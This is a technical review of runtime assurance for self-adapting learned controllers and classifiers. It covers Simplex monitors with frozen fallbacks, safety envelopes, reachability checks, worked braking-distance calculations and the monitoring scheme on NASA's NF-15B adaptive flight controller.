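# Runtime assurance with a frozen fallback for self-adapting learned components

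## Adaptive components, frozen fallbacks and the assurance case

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and intervening before it breaks a safety limit. Engineers use it for components whose behaviour they cannot fully verify beforehand, such as neural networks. The task is harder with some learned components because they keep changing their own parameters (the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs) after they enter service. One way to make such a component tolerable is to run it beside a frozen fallback, a controller or model whose parameters its developers fixed before deployment, and to switch to the fallback when a monitor detects trouble.

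### Learning in service

Most deployed networks are static. Their developers train and test them, then ship one fixed set of parameters. An adaptive component keeps updating its parameters in service, using data it measures or receives.

In early 2006, for example, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with small neural networks in its control system. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how the system compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model, a set of simple equations for how a well-behaved aircraft should respond to the stick. The difference between the two is the tracking error. Three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, computed sums of a few signals with adjustable weights, and each sum corrected a control command. The learning rule ran eighty times a second. Whenever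 an error exceeded a threshold, the rule adjusted the corresponding weight until the error fell back below the threshold.

To test the networks, the engineers locked the left stabilator, one of the tail surfaces that give the aircraft most of its pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and considerable unwanted roll. The networks received no information about what had failed. NASA's summary of the programme, *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, calls this scheme "direct adaptive" because it reduces the error regardless of the cause.

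An image classifier can adapt with even less information, using only its own predictions on unlabelled images. For each image it outputs a probability for every class, and the entropy of that output, H = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two classes, a 50–50 output has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 output has one of 0.06. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for lowering this entropy on the images a deployed classifier receives. The method adjusts only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which make up under one per cent of its parameters. After the classifier predicts on a batch, the method computes how the entropy of those predictions depends on the scales and shifts, and changes them in the direction that lowers it. The new values apply from the next batch, and the process continues for as long as images arrive.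 The method also re-estimates the normalisation layers' statistics from each new batch.

Tent lowers the entropy of a model's predictions because, on corrupted images, more confident predictions have been observed to be correct more often. For a single image, a model could lower entropy trivially by putting all the probability on the class it already ranks highest. To prevent this, Tent optimises over whole batches, using the same parameters for every image in a batch.

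Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed predictive model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists many later methods that refine Tent's objective. Tent and the flight controller both use unsupervised adaptation, meaning they adapt from unlabelled data with no person approving each change. One difference between them is very important for safety. The flight controller measures a real error against a known target, so a bad weight change can show up as worse tracking, while the classifier adapts using only its own confidence, and its entropy is low even when it is confidently wrong.

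### Why people want it, and why it troubles assurance

The case for letting a learned component adapt in service is that conditions can change before developers are able to retrain it. Weather changes, sensors degrade, aircraft suffer damage, and a medical device may meet patients unlike those in its training data. Labels would allow ordinary retraining, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model has to produce answers on new data before anyone can collect and annotate it. For machines trained in simulators, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, add that no simulator exactly matches the real plant (the physical system under control) and that some events in service are of kinds nobody foresaw. They therefore let the controller keep learning in the real plant.

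The gains can be large. On a standard set of small photographs with severe artificial corruption, adding Tent to a fixed classifier cut its error from 40.8% to 14.3%, and on a harder version with a hundred classes, from 67.2% to 37.3%.

The same experiments show that adaptation can also increase error. When a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers was moved to handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the data. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits and moved to house numbers, Tent raised error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Measuring these errors requires labels, which the operator of a deployed system would not have. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, note that adapted models sometimes collapse to near-zero accuracy, often silently.

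Even when adaptation works, it makes the system harder to vouch for. Call the parameters at deployment θ₀ and those after t updates θₜ. Every test report, verification result and accuracy figure concerns θ₀, which the system no longer uses. It is running θₜ, which may well be better, but nobody has tested it and the next update will replace it. Rushby explains in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* that conventional flight certification avoids this problem by examining a final configuration that will not change in operation.

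*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety for networks that predict the consequences of actions, calls the missing step "assurance renewal", which means determining whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. The review finds that existing methods can make adaptation orderly without showing that an updated component keeps every property of its predecessor. Repeating the original tests after each update rarely solves this. An adaptive flight controller changes its weights many times a second, too often to retest each time, and a classifier that adapts because labels are missing has no labels for testing it under the new conditions.

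### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, control engineers faced a version of this problem in which people, rather than algorithms, made the changes. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues wanted to upgrade the software of factories and defence systems without stopping them. Operators were refusing upgrades, often for good reason. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to risk another.

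The usual protection against computer failure was to run copies of the software on several machines and take a majority vote. Sha and colleagues saw that this fails for upgrades. The copies all contain the same bugs, and voting also leads to what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the vote cancels the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

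Their solution was to stop requiring redundant components to produce the same outputs. Two components are "analytically redundant" if both satisfy the same requirements, even if their outputs differ. An oxygen mask backs up cabin pressurisation in this sense, because it keeps passengers alive even though it is a poorer way to breathe. A crude, trusted controller can back up a sophisticated one in the same way, provided the system monitors the state of the plant instead of comparing the controllers' outputs.

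The team demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if they introduced bugs, and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

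The resulting Simplex architecture has three parts. The first is a complex controller that runs the system in normal operation and has no proof of safety. In a self-adapting system, this is the adaptive component. The second is a fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps the system safe under stated conditions. The third is a monitor, also verified by engineers, that reads the system's state and selects which controller runs it. The switch to the fallback is called a takeover, and the switch back is called a return.

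*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) has the monitor switch to the fallback if the latest command would, within one time step, take the system out of the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the fallback can guarantee safety. The paper's example is a rover whose fallback simply brakes as hard as possible. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the rover needs 2 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch while the nearest obstacle is still more than 2 metres away.

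Authors name the parts differently, and Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, have a third set of terms:

| Part | Phan and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Nesti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unverified controller | Neural controller | HP-Student | High-performance controller |
| Fallback controller | Baseline controller | HA-Teacher | Safe controller |
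| Monitor | Decision module | Coordinator | Safety monitor |

### Moving the burden of proof

Simplex is attractive because it changes what engineers have to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it may act on the physical system only while the monitor's conditions hold. As a result, not every safety claim about the whole system has to assume that the learned controller is correct.

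The assurance case depends instead on the simple parts. Engineers must show that the fallback keeps the system safe starting from any state in the recoverable set, and that the monitor triggers the takeover while the state is still inside that set. They must also show that the complex controller cannot interfere, for instance by crashing the computer or using up the processor time the fallback needs. To address this, the 1995 design routed a module's outside communication through the trusted unit and optionally gave that unit higher priority on the processor. Nesti and colleagues run their neural networks in a separate virtual machine, so that a fault or intrusion there does not spread to the safety functions on the same chip.

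None of these proofs refers to the parameters of the complex controller, so a design for occasional upgrades by engineers can extend to a component that upgrades itself continually. Cao and colleagues explicitly make this extension, claiming safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds. The proofs do not cover performance, though. If the adaptive component degrades, the system should stay safe but will spend more time under the fallback, which performs less well.

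### Two kinds of frozen fallback

The word "fallback" can refer to a fallback controller or a source model, which offer very different assurance. A fallback controller acts on a physical system. If their description of the system is accurate, engineers know in advance that the controller will keep the system safe when it starts from any state in the controller's recoverable set. A source model is a copy of a predictive model from before any adaptation in service, and its developers know in advance how often it errs on data like their test data.

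Each fallback is weakest where adaptation is most attractive. A jammed tail surface is a good reason to adapt, but it may also make the description behind the fallback controller's proof outdated. The problem is clearer for the source model. People adapt a model because its inputs have shifted, and returning to θ₀ restores the tested parameters but not the tested conditions. For example, the classifier that got 67.2% of corrupted images wrong was a source model.

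Source models also call for caution because they have the same architecture and training data as the adapted models they would replace. Reverting to a source model can undo damage done by adaptation, but the source model is likely to share any blind spots left by the original training. Simplex replaced voting because copies share their faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the design from control to the perception of surroundings, likewise notes that redundancy in learned components protects best when the redundant parts use different algorithms or sensors.

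### What an assurance case is

Whether either fallback is good enough depends on the argument it must support. An assurance case is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use; many authors call it a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the elements of such a case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence consists of artefacts, such as test results or proofs, that establish facts, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

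Assumptions are the remaining element, and the easiest to leave unstated. Rushby writes parts of a case as a theorem, A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C, meaning that the claim C follows from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and a system description S. For the braking rover, C might be that it never hits anything in a certain warehouse. The evidence would include brake tests, measurements of the monitor's reaction time and the proof about stopping distance. The assumptions would include a dry floor and a sensor that detects every obstacle in time. If an assumption is false, the rover may crash even though the proof is correct.

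Adaptation weakens this structure at S. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), the autonomous-systems safety standard UL 4600 counts an argument as valid if factual, objective evidence supports all its claims. A test report on θ₀ can be factual without supporting a claim about θₜ. With a fallback controller, engineers can try to prove the theorem for any output the adaptive component might produce, so that S need not include the component's parameters. They cannot prove such a theorem for a source model, so the case for it has to rest on statistics about how often the adapted model errs, how soon an alarm would reveal the errors, and how much better the old parameters would do.

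Zheng and colleagues argue that a snapshot taken before deployment is not enough to certify a system that changes, and that an assurance case should show which assumptions each claim depends on. It remains an open question whether a frozen fallback can support enough of the assurance case to justify letting a component rewrite its own parameters without labels or review. If it can, what criteria must govern when the fallback takes over, and when control returns to a component that may have changed in the meantime?

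## The safety envelope and the switch to a verified controller

A monitor that waits until a system is unsafe will act too late, because vehicles and machines have inertia. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore base takeover on whether the system can still recover from its present state, which is a stricter test than whether it is still safe.

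### Safe, recoverable and invariant sets

A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The safe set contains every state that meets the safety requirements. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, and is usually smaller than the safe set. A set is invariant under the fallback if the system never leaves it while the fallback is in control.

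*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between safe and recoverable states with a variable x that must stay between −3 and 8. The fallback sends x down when it is between 0 and 5, and up when it is between −5 and 0. Outside those ranges, it leaves the plant on its current course. If the advanced controller has driven x up to 6 and x is still rising, the state is safe because x is well within its limits, but it is not recoverable because the fallback would let x climb past 8.

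For switching, engineers need a set R of safe states that is invariant under the fallback. The monitor applies the Simplex architecture's one-step check to R. It uses a model of the plant to calculate F(s, u), the set of all states the plant might reach by the end of the control period, given the current state s and the proposed command u. The command passes only if F(s, u) lies entirely inside R.

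A system that starts in R stays there under this rule. If a command passes the check, the next state is also in R. If it fails, the fallback acts from a state in R and keeps the system there, because R is invariant under the fallback. The same reasoning applies in every later period. The argument does not depend on the adaptive component's parameters, but it uses the plant model both to calculate F and to prove that R is invariant.

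Engineers seldom know the exact recoverable set, so they calculate a subset of it to use as the safety envelope. If the subset is much too small, the system remains safe but the fallback takes over needlessly often. If the calculated set includes states outside the recoverable set, the fallback may take over too late.

### Ellipsoidal envelopes

For a system that a controller holds near an equilibrium, such as a balanced pole, a common choice of envelope is an ellipsoid. Let s be the column of deviations from the equilibrium. The envelope contains every state for which

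sᵀPs ≤ 1,

where P is a symmetric matrix that makes sᵀPs positive for every s other than zero. The matrix determines how much each deviation counts and how deviations combine. Suppose, for instance, that s contains a pole's angle θ in radians and its angular speed ω in radians per second, and that sᵀPs works out to 25θ² + 8θω + ω². A pole that leans by 0.1 radians and is falling further at 0.5 radians per second scores 0.9, close to the limit. A pole with the same lean that is swinging back upright at the same speed scores only 0.1.

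To prove that the ellipsoid is invariant, engineers show that sᵀPs always falls while the fallback is in control, so the state can only move inwards. If the plant and the fallback together obey a linear equation ds/dt = As, sᵀPs changes at the rate sᵀ(AᵀP + PA)s. Engineers look for a P that makes this rate negative for every nonzero s and keeps the whole ellipsoid inside the safe set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that for linear plants with linear limits, solving a linear matrix inequality yields both a fallback and a switching rule. There is no such direct method for nonlinear plants.

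The check takes very little computing time. On the pendulum built by Nesti and colleagues, which has four state variables, computing sᵀPs took less than 0.4 microseconds, and the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds.

The monitor should trigger the takeover at a threshold below 1. A state that scores 0.99 passes the check, but it may be outside the envelope before the next one. If no possible command can raise the score by more than 0.1 in one control period, a threshold of 0.9 ensures that any state that passes stays inside the envelope until the next check. Alternatively, the monitor can predict the next state and compare the predicted score with 1. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing resources were tight, their ellipsoid was a coarse underestimate of the recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They still advise other designers to account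 for the problem.

A lower threshold can also compensate for errors in the ellipsoid. Nesti and colleagues looked for points on its boundary from which the fallback would fail, repeating their simulations with the model's parameters varied by 5%. They found none, and suggest shrinking the ellipsoid if any are found. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

A safety bound estimated from sampled simulations can fail in situations the samples did not cover. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller steer a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, with a simple path-following algorithm as the fallback. From nearly 1.2 million simulations they concluded that, if the fallback took over inside the envelope, the robot would stray at most 0.681 metres. They subtracted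 the 0.05 metres that the robot could travel in one control period and set the limit at 0.631 metres. They then tested the complete system in a more detailed simulator. On a square track the robot strayed 0.708 metres with a fully trained controller and 0.936 metres with a deliberately undertrained one. Both distances exceeded the calculated bound of 0.681 metres, although the robot still met its 1-metre requirement. The track's sharp corners had created situations that the random paths in the original simulations did not cover.

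### Checking ahead during operation

A fixed envelope has to hold under every condition the engineers allow for, so it is often too cautious for current conditions. Reachability analysis reduces this caution but requires more computation. From the current state, an algorithm calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach within a chosen horizon, provided the plant model is right. The monitor switches to the fallback if this set includes an unsafe state or extends beyond the recoverable set. The exact set is usually too complicated to calculate, so at each step the algorithm encloses it in a slightly larger and simpler shape, such as a box. The excess accumulates as the horizon lengthens and can cause false alarms, but it cannot make the monitor miss a real danger.

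*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) showed that small embedded processors could do the reachability calculation in real time. The method combined analysis before deployment with reachability checks during operation. On an inverted pendulum, it more than doubled the size of the region that engineers could verify as recoverable.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, applied the idea to a one-tenth-scale racing car with learned steering. In each 50-millisecond control period, the monitor had 25 milliseconds to calculate where the car could go over the next second if the steering command stayed the same. It started with coarse time steps and, while time remained, repeated the calculation with steps half as long.

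The learned controllers drove less of the time as speed increased. In simulations with traffic cones on the track, a network trained to imitate a path-following controller drove 83% of the time at 0.5 metres per second and 33% at 1.5 metres per second. On the real car's much narrower track, the learned controllers drove between 9% and 26% of the time. One reason was the assumption that steering stays constant, which Musau and colleagues call quite conservative.

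None of the 80 runs on the real car ended in a collision, but 93 of the 1,440 simulated runs did. Musau and colleagues had not verified their fallback, an algorithm that steers towards gaps between obstacles. The car could therefore enter a state that was proved safe for the next second but from which every possible path led to a crash.

Maderbacher and colleagues require a verified recoverable set, but they enlarge it during operation. When a command would take the plant outside the known set, their algorithm tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the new states. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the set and allows the command. In the example with x between −3 and 8, the known recoverable set initially runs from −1 to 2, and one proof extends its upper bound to 4.

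In simulations of a racing car, calculating the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Each later proof took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. If a proof doesn't finish in time, the fallback takes over, and the proof's result can be used next time. Engineers can choose how large a region each proof should cover. Over 15,000 control periods, the smallest region setting required 2,945 successful proofs, and the fallback intervened 123 times. The largest required only 803 successful proofs, but more of the attempts failed, and the fallback intervened 268 times.

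The number of proofs fell after the first lap and settled at about 40 per lap, because the advanced controller, whose parameters were fixed, kept returning to similar states. A component that keeps changing its own parameters might keep reaching new states, so the number of proofs per lap might never settle.

The algorithm by Maderbacher and colleagues can also repair the fallback. For x = 6, it finds that two "down" commands lead back to the recoverable set and adds them to the fallback's rules. The fallback is then no longer frozen. The repairs were also slow, taking 4 hours for ten simulated laps of one circuit and 18 hours for another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making them in a simulator before deployment.

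Designers can also do almost all the calculation beforehand without relying on a single envelope. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, divide the possible values of a changing condition, in their case the curvature of a robot's path, into intervals and calculate a recoverable set for each in advance. During operation, the monitor determines which intervals could apply while the fallback is recovering the system, and accepts only states that belong to all the corresponding sets. With two fallback controllers to choose from, this check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

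### Black-Box Simplex: a stored way out

Verifying a fallback controller can be difficult or impossible, especially if it is a neural network. Black-Box Simplex, a design by Mehmood and colleagues, removes the need to verify the fallback because the monitor always keeps an escape plan that it has already checked.

A plan is a finite sequence of commands. It is "permanently safe" if executing it, and then repeating its last command for ever, keeps the plant safe under every disturbance in the model. A car's plan might be to steer to the roadside, stop and remain stopped. Each control period has four steps:

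1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which nobody has verified, builds a plan that begins with this command and then brings the plant to safety.
3. The monitor tests the plan on the plant model. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If not, or if the test takes too long, the stored plan stays.
4. The plant executes the first command of the stored plan, and the rest of the plan remains in storage.

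The plant executes the learned controller's commands as long as each new plan passes the test. When a plan fails, the plant continues with the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they add a second one. Under it, the learned controller keeps control throughout if it proposes only commands that leave some escape open, the second controller always finds an escape plan when one exists, and the monitor always accepts that plan.

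Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The planner used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with the required separation set to 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and so fly closer to their intended routes.

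In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues identify a more complicated monitor as the main trade-off of this approach. For seven simple robots with sensor noise or disturbed motion, testing a plan took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop. The aircraft model simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. The largest test had fifteen aircraft and a new decision every two seconds, so one processor core simulating the aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions. Longer escape plans would need faster code or more processors.

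The aircraft tests also used simulation without disturbances. Covering disturbances would require reachability analysis, which Mehmood and colleagues considered intractable for large nonlinear systems.

A stored plan also depends more on the plant model than a fallback controller does, because the plan is a fixed list of commands and cannot use new measurements of the plant to correct small errors. Without such corrections, uncertainty about the robots' velocities in the robot tests made the set of possible positions grow with every step.

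Other safety tools are also moving from proof before deployment to proof during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) takes this approach with certificates, which are functions used to show that a controlled system is safe. A neural network can learn these functions. The method verifies a certificate only over a short horizon ahead of the current state and needs no computation in advance.

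### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

For example, a vehicle may be travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. An adaptive component controls its speed, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, during which the adaptive component remains in control and can at worst accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s², the engine's maximum.

In those 0.3 seconds the vehicle covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 6.1 metres, and its speed rises to 20.9 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 20.9² / (2 × 5) = 43.7 metres. The takeover must therefore begin while the obstacle is at least 49.8 metres away. In general, for speed v, delay τ, worst-case acceleration a and braking deceleration b, the takeover distance is

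d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b.

A distance of 49.8 metres is enough whatever the component has learned, even if it has learned to accelerate towards obstacles. But the formula needs a trustworthy value for *a*. Here that value comes from the engine's physical limit; in other systems it can come from an independent limit on the component's output.

Now suppose that rain has made the road slippery and the fallback can brake at only 3.5 m/s²:

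| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Braking deceleration | 5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Distance covered during the delay | 6.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Speed when braking begins | 20.9 m/s | 20.9 m/s |
| Braking distance | 43.7 m | 62.4 m |
| Takeover distance required | 49.8 m | 68.5 m |
| Impact speed if takeover begins at 49.8 m | none | 11.4 m/s |

If the monitor still uses the dry-road threshold, only 43.7 metres remain when braking begins. The square of the speed at the obstacle is 20.9² − 2 × 3.5 × 43.7, or about 131, so the vehicle hits it at 11.4 metres per second (41 kilometres per hour). The monitor, the switch and the fallback have all worked as designed, but at 20 metres per second, a distance of 49.8 metres is recoverable on the dry road and not on the wet one.

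Real brakes add further terms to the takeover distance. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models hydraulic brakes whose force builds up gradually, with a time constant of 150 milliseconds. In the example, this gradual build-up would add about 3 metres on either road.

Engineers can also reverse the calculation to find the highest safe speed at each distance. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) does this for a car that must stay at least 10 metres behind another. The permitted speed is √(V² + 2K(d − 10)), where V is the speed of the car in front, d is the distance to it and K is the braking limit. The paper's example sets K at 6 m/s². If the road allowed only weaker braking, the permitted speeds would be too high.

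### When the plant no longer matches the model

The safety guarantee holds whatever the learner does, provided the figure of 5 m/s² is correct. Worn tyres, a heavier load or a different surface can make it wrong, and successful adaptation to such changes may hide the error. On a slippery road, for example, the learner might brake early and steer gently, so the vehicle would keep driving smoothly and give no sign that the fallback's threshold was out of date.

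Experiments with real and simulated vehicles show the same dependence. In Musau and colleagues' simulations, more than half of the 93 collisions happened at the highest speed with controllers trained by imitation. They eliminated these collisions in later runs by extending the look-ahead time beyond one second. They had originally chosen one second based on how quickly the real car could stop, but the simulator's friction was quite different.

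Jäger and colleagues' 2026 system needed to predict only one control period ahead when the simulated robot followed the equations used in the proof. Jäger and colleagues had to work out a new prediction horizon for a more realistic simulator, which included effects that those equations left out. Nesti and colleagues based their rover's speed limits near obstacles on trials on a slippery laboratory floor, so a different floor could require different limits.

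Engineers could design for the worst case by assuming a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² at all times. The vehicle would then be safe on both roads, but on a dry road the fallback would take control 18.7 metres earlier than necessary. At 49.8 metres from an obstacle, the adaptive component could drive at no more than about 16.8 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

The engineers must also decide what worst case the monitor should assume. On ice that limited braking to 1 m/s², the takeover distance would be about 225 metres, so a monitor set for ice would rarely leave the adaptive component in control in ordinary traffic. With any less cautious setting, the assurance case has to state which roads it covers, and something has to keep the vehicle off the others.

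Statistics can help engineers choose a bound. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* treats stopping distance as a distribution and estimates it by simulating many combinations of vehicle and road conditions. Engineers could then choose a takeover distance that suffices in, say, 99.9% of cases. The safety claim would then be probabilistic, and it would hold only if the simulated mix of conditions resembled the real one.

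The other reply is to update the plant model during operation. In the braking example this takes very little computation, because the vehicle only has to put a new value of b into the formula. For more complicated plants, a new model means a new recoverable set, which may take minutes to calculate. The method in Jäger and colleagues' 2026 paper avoids the wait by preparing sets for different conditions in advance. But it works only for conditions within the range chosen at design time, and the monitor must know which of them will hold for the whole recovery.

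A more serious drawback of updating the model is that the assurance case then depends on the estimator's accuracy. If the estimator overestimates the grip, the monitor will begin the takeover too late. Engineers introduced the frozen fallback so that safety would not depend on a component that learns in service, and an adaptive plant model restores that dependence.

Grip is also hardest to estimate near the tyres' limit, where the estimate matters most. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) describes a controller that learns about tyre friction from the relation between tyre force and slip. Its tyre model holds in normal driving but fails once the tyres saturate, meaning that they have reached the limit of their grip, so a separate monitor determines which data the estimator may use. An emergency stop takes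 the tyres close to saturation, so the fallback needs information about conditions for which ordinary driving provides little evidence. A vehicle also cannot measure the grip of a road surface it has not yet reached.

One compromise is to let the estimate lengthen the takeover distance but never shorten it below a fixed minimum. A bad estimate then cannot make the vehicle less safe than the minimum alone would. But on roads where the minimum is too short, safety still depends on the estimator.

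### Verifying the switch itself

Even with a correct plant model, a mistake in the switching logic can make the system unsafe. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center address this by using PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove a general rule for Simplex systems, which they then apply to drones. They treat the untrusted controller as a black box and assume that the monitor checks the switching condition at least once every τ seconds, rather than continuously.

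The rule uses three conditions. S is the safety requirement, M is the condition under which the untrusted controller may stay in charge, and G is a condition that must hold when the fallback takes over. In the braking example, S means that the vehicle has not hit the obstacle. M means that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the takeover distance, and G means that it is at least the braking distance from the current speed. The engineers then have to prove three things:

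- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- If the untrusted controller runs from a safe state, with M checked every τ seconds, S continues to hold, and G holds whenever M fails.
- If the fallback starts when G holds, S holds from then on.

In the braking example, the second proof accounts for the 6.1 metres covered during the delay, and the third for the 43.7 metres of braking. Once engineers have supplied all three proofs, the general rule establishes that the whole system is safe, however often control passes to the fallback. Another version of the rule covers systems that return control to the untrusted component.

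The black box is still subject to some constraints. In each of the drone examples, the second proof relies on a limit to the aircraft's speed. In one example, the aircraft must stay inside a circular region. The untrusted controller may fly it only within a smaller inner circle, and the fallback turns it back if it goes beyond that. Slagel and colleagues calculate that the band between the two circles must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft could fly at top speed between two checks, plus twice the radius of its widest turn. In another example, trying to complete the proof revealed an upper limit on τ that the system had to meet. Formal verification can thus produce requirements for sensors as well as confirm a finished design.

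A computer-checked proof applies only to the exact formula that the computer checked. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, one drone follows another, and the paper prints a formula for the gap at which the follower must start to brake. With no extra safety margin, the formula gives 39.8 metres for a follower that flies at up to 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 m/s², a monitor that checks every 0.3 seconds, and a leader that may be stationary. But braking alone takes 40 metres, and the follower may travel another 6 before it starts to brake. The error may be only a misprint, since the proof is in a separate file, but the proof would not cover a monitor programmed from the printed formula, which would switch too late.

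Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the sides of their rover small because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in a narrow corridor. They considered this acceptable partly because the neural network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. That limit was part of the untrusted component, and in a later test they simulated an attack that doubled it. The rover swerved more and entered the slow-speed zones several times, but it finished the course without a safety stop. The result is reassuring about that corridor, but they had justified the small side zones partly by a speed limit that an attack could raise.

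## Limits on the adaptive component's output, as flown on NASA's F-15

NASA's NF-15B was a modified F-15 whose neural networks learned in flight. Engineers put the safety limits in the aircraft's flight control computers, where the networks could not change them. Their first monitor, which checked the aircraft's motion, failed in simulation. They then added a second, which checked the networks' commands.

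### One research computer, four flight control channels

The NF-15B had no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so it needed a working computer to fly. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe four redundant flight control channels with three processors each. Two processors in each channel ran the conventional control laws and managed redundancy, and the third ran research control laws. The research laws used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which surface movements would produce the response the pilot wanted, and corrected the remaining error by feedback. The neural networks added a further correction.

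The networks ran on a single, separate research computer. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this "single-string" design simplified the hardware and software but added risk. The research computer had no duplicates to outvote it if it failed, whereas in a four-channel system the other three channels can outvote a failed one.

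The conventional control laws were the frozen fallback. When a monitor in the flight control computers detected trouble, it disengaged the networks and reverted to those laws. The monitor and the fallback both ran on these redundant computers, so a crash of the research computer could not disable them.

### The learning rule

Each network's correction was the weighted sum U = WᵀB, where B is a list of inputs and W a list of weights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes give the rule that changed the weights, which amounts to

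ΔW = −G(eB + L|e|W)Δt.

Here e is an error signal that the system computed from the tracking error and its running total. G is the adaptation gain, which sets the learning speed, and L is a term that restrains the growth of the weights. The time step Δt was 0.0125 seconds.

The term eB changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input, so an input that tends to be large when the error is large soon gets a large weight. The update has a minus sign because the research laws, as Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe them, subtracted the network's correction from their own command. If the nose rose too slowly, the correction fell and the command increased. The term L|e|W pulls every weight back towards zero. With a constant error and input, the two terms balance once the weight's size reaches B/L, so the weight stops growing even though the error persists.

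The engineers also capped the size of each weight and set a dead zone, a range of small errors that the rule ignored. They set the dead zone's thresholds at 120% of the errors they observed in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft performing moderately aggressive manoeuvres.

Larson and colleagues also cite a proof that the network's weights and the tracking error stay bounded. But a bounded command can still be dangerous, and the proof covers the learning rule but not processor failures or programming mistakes. The worst case the engineers considered was a "hardover", in which the network's command jumps to an extreme value and stays there.

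### Fixed limits on the aircraft's motion

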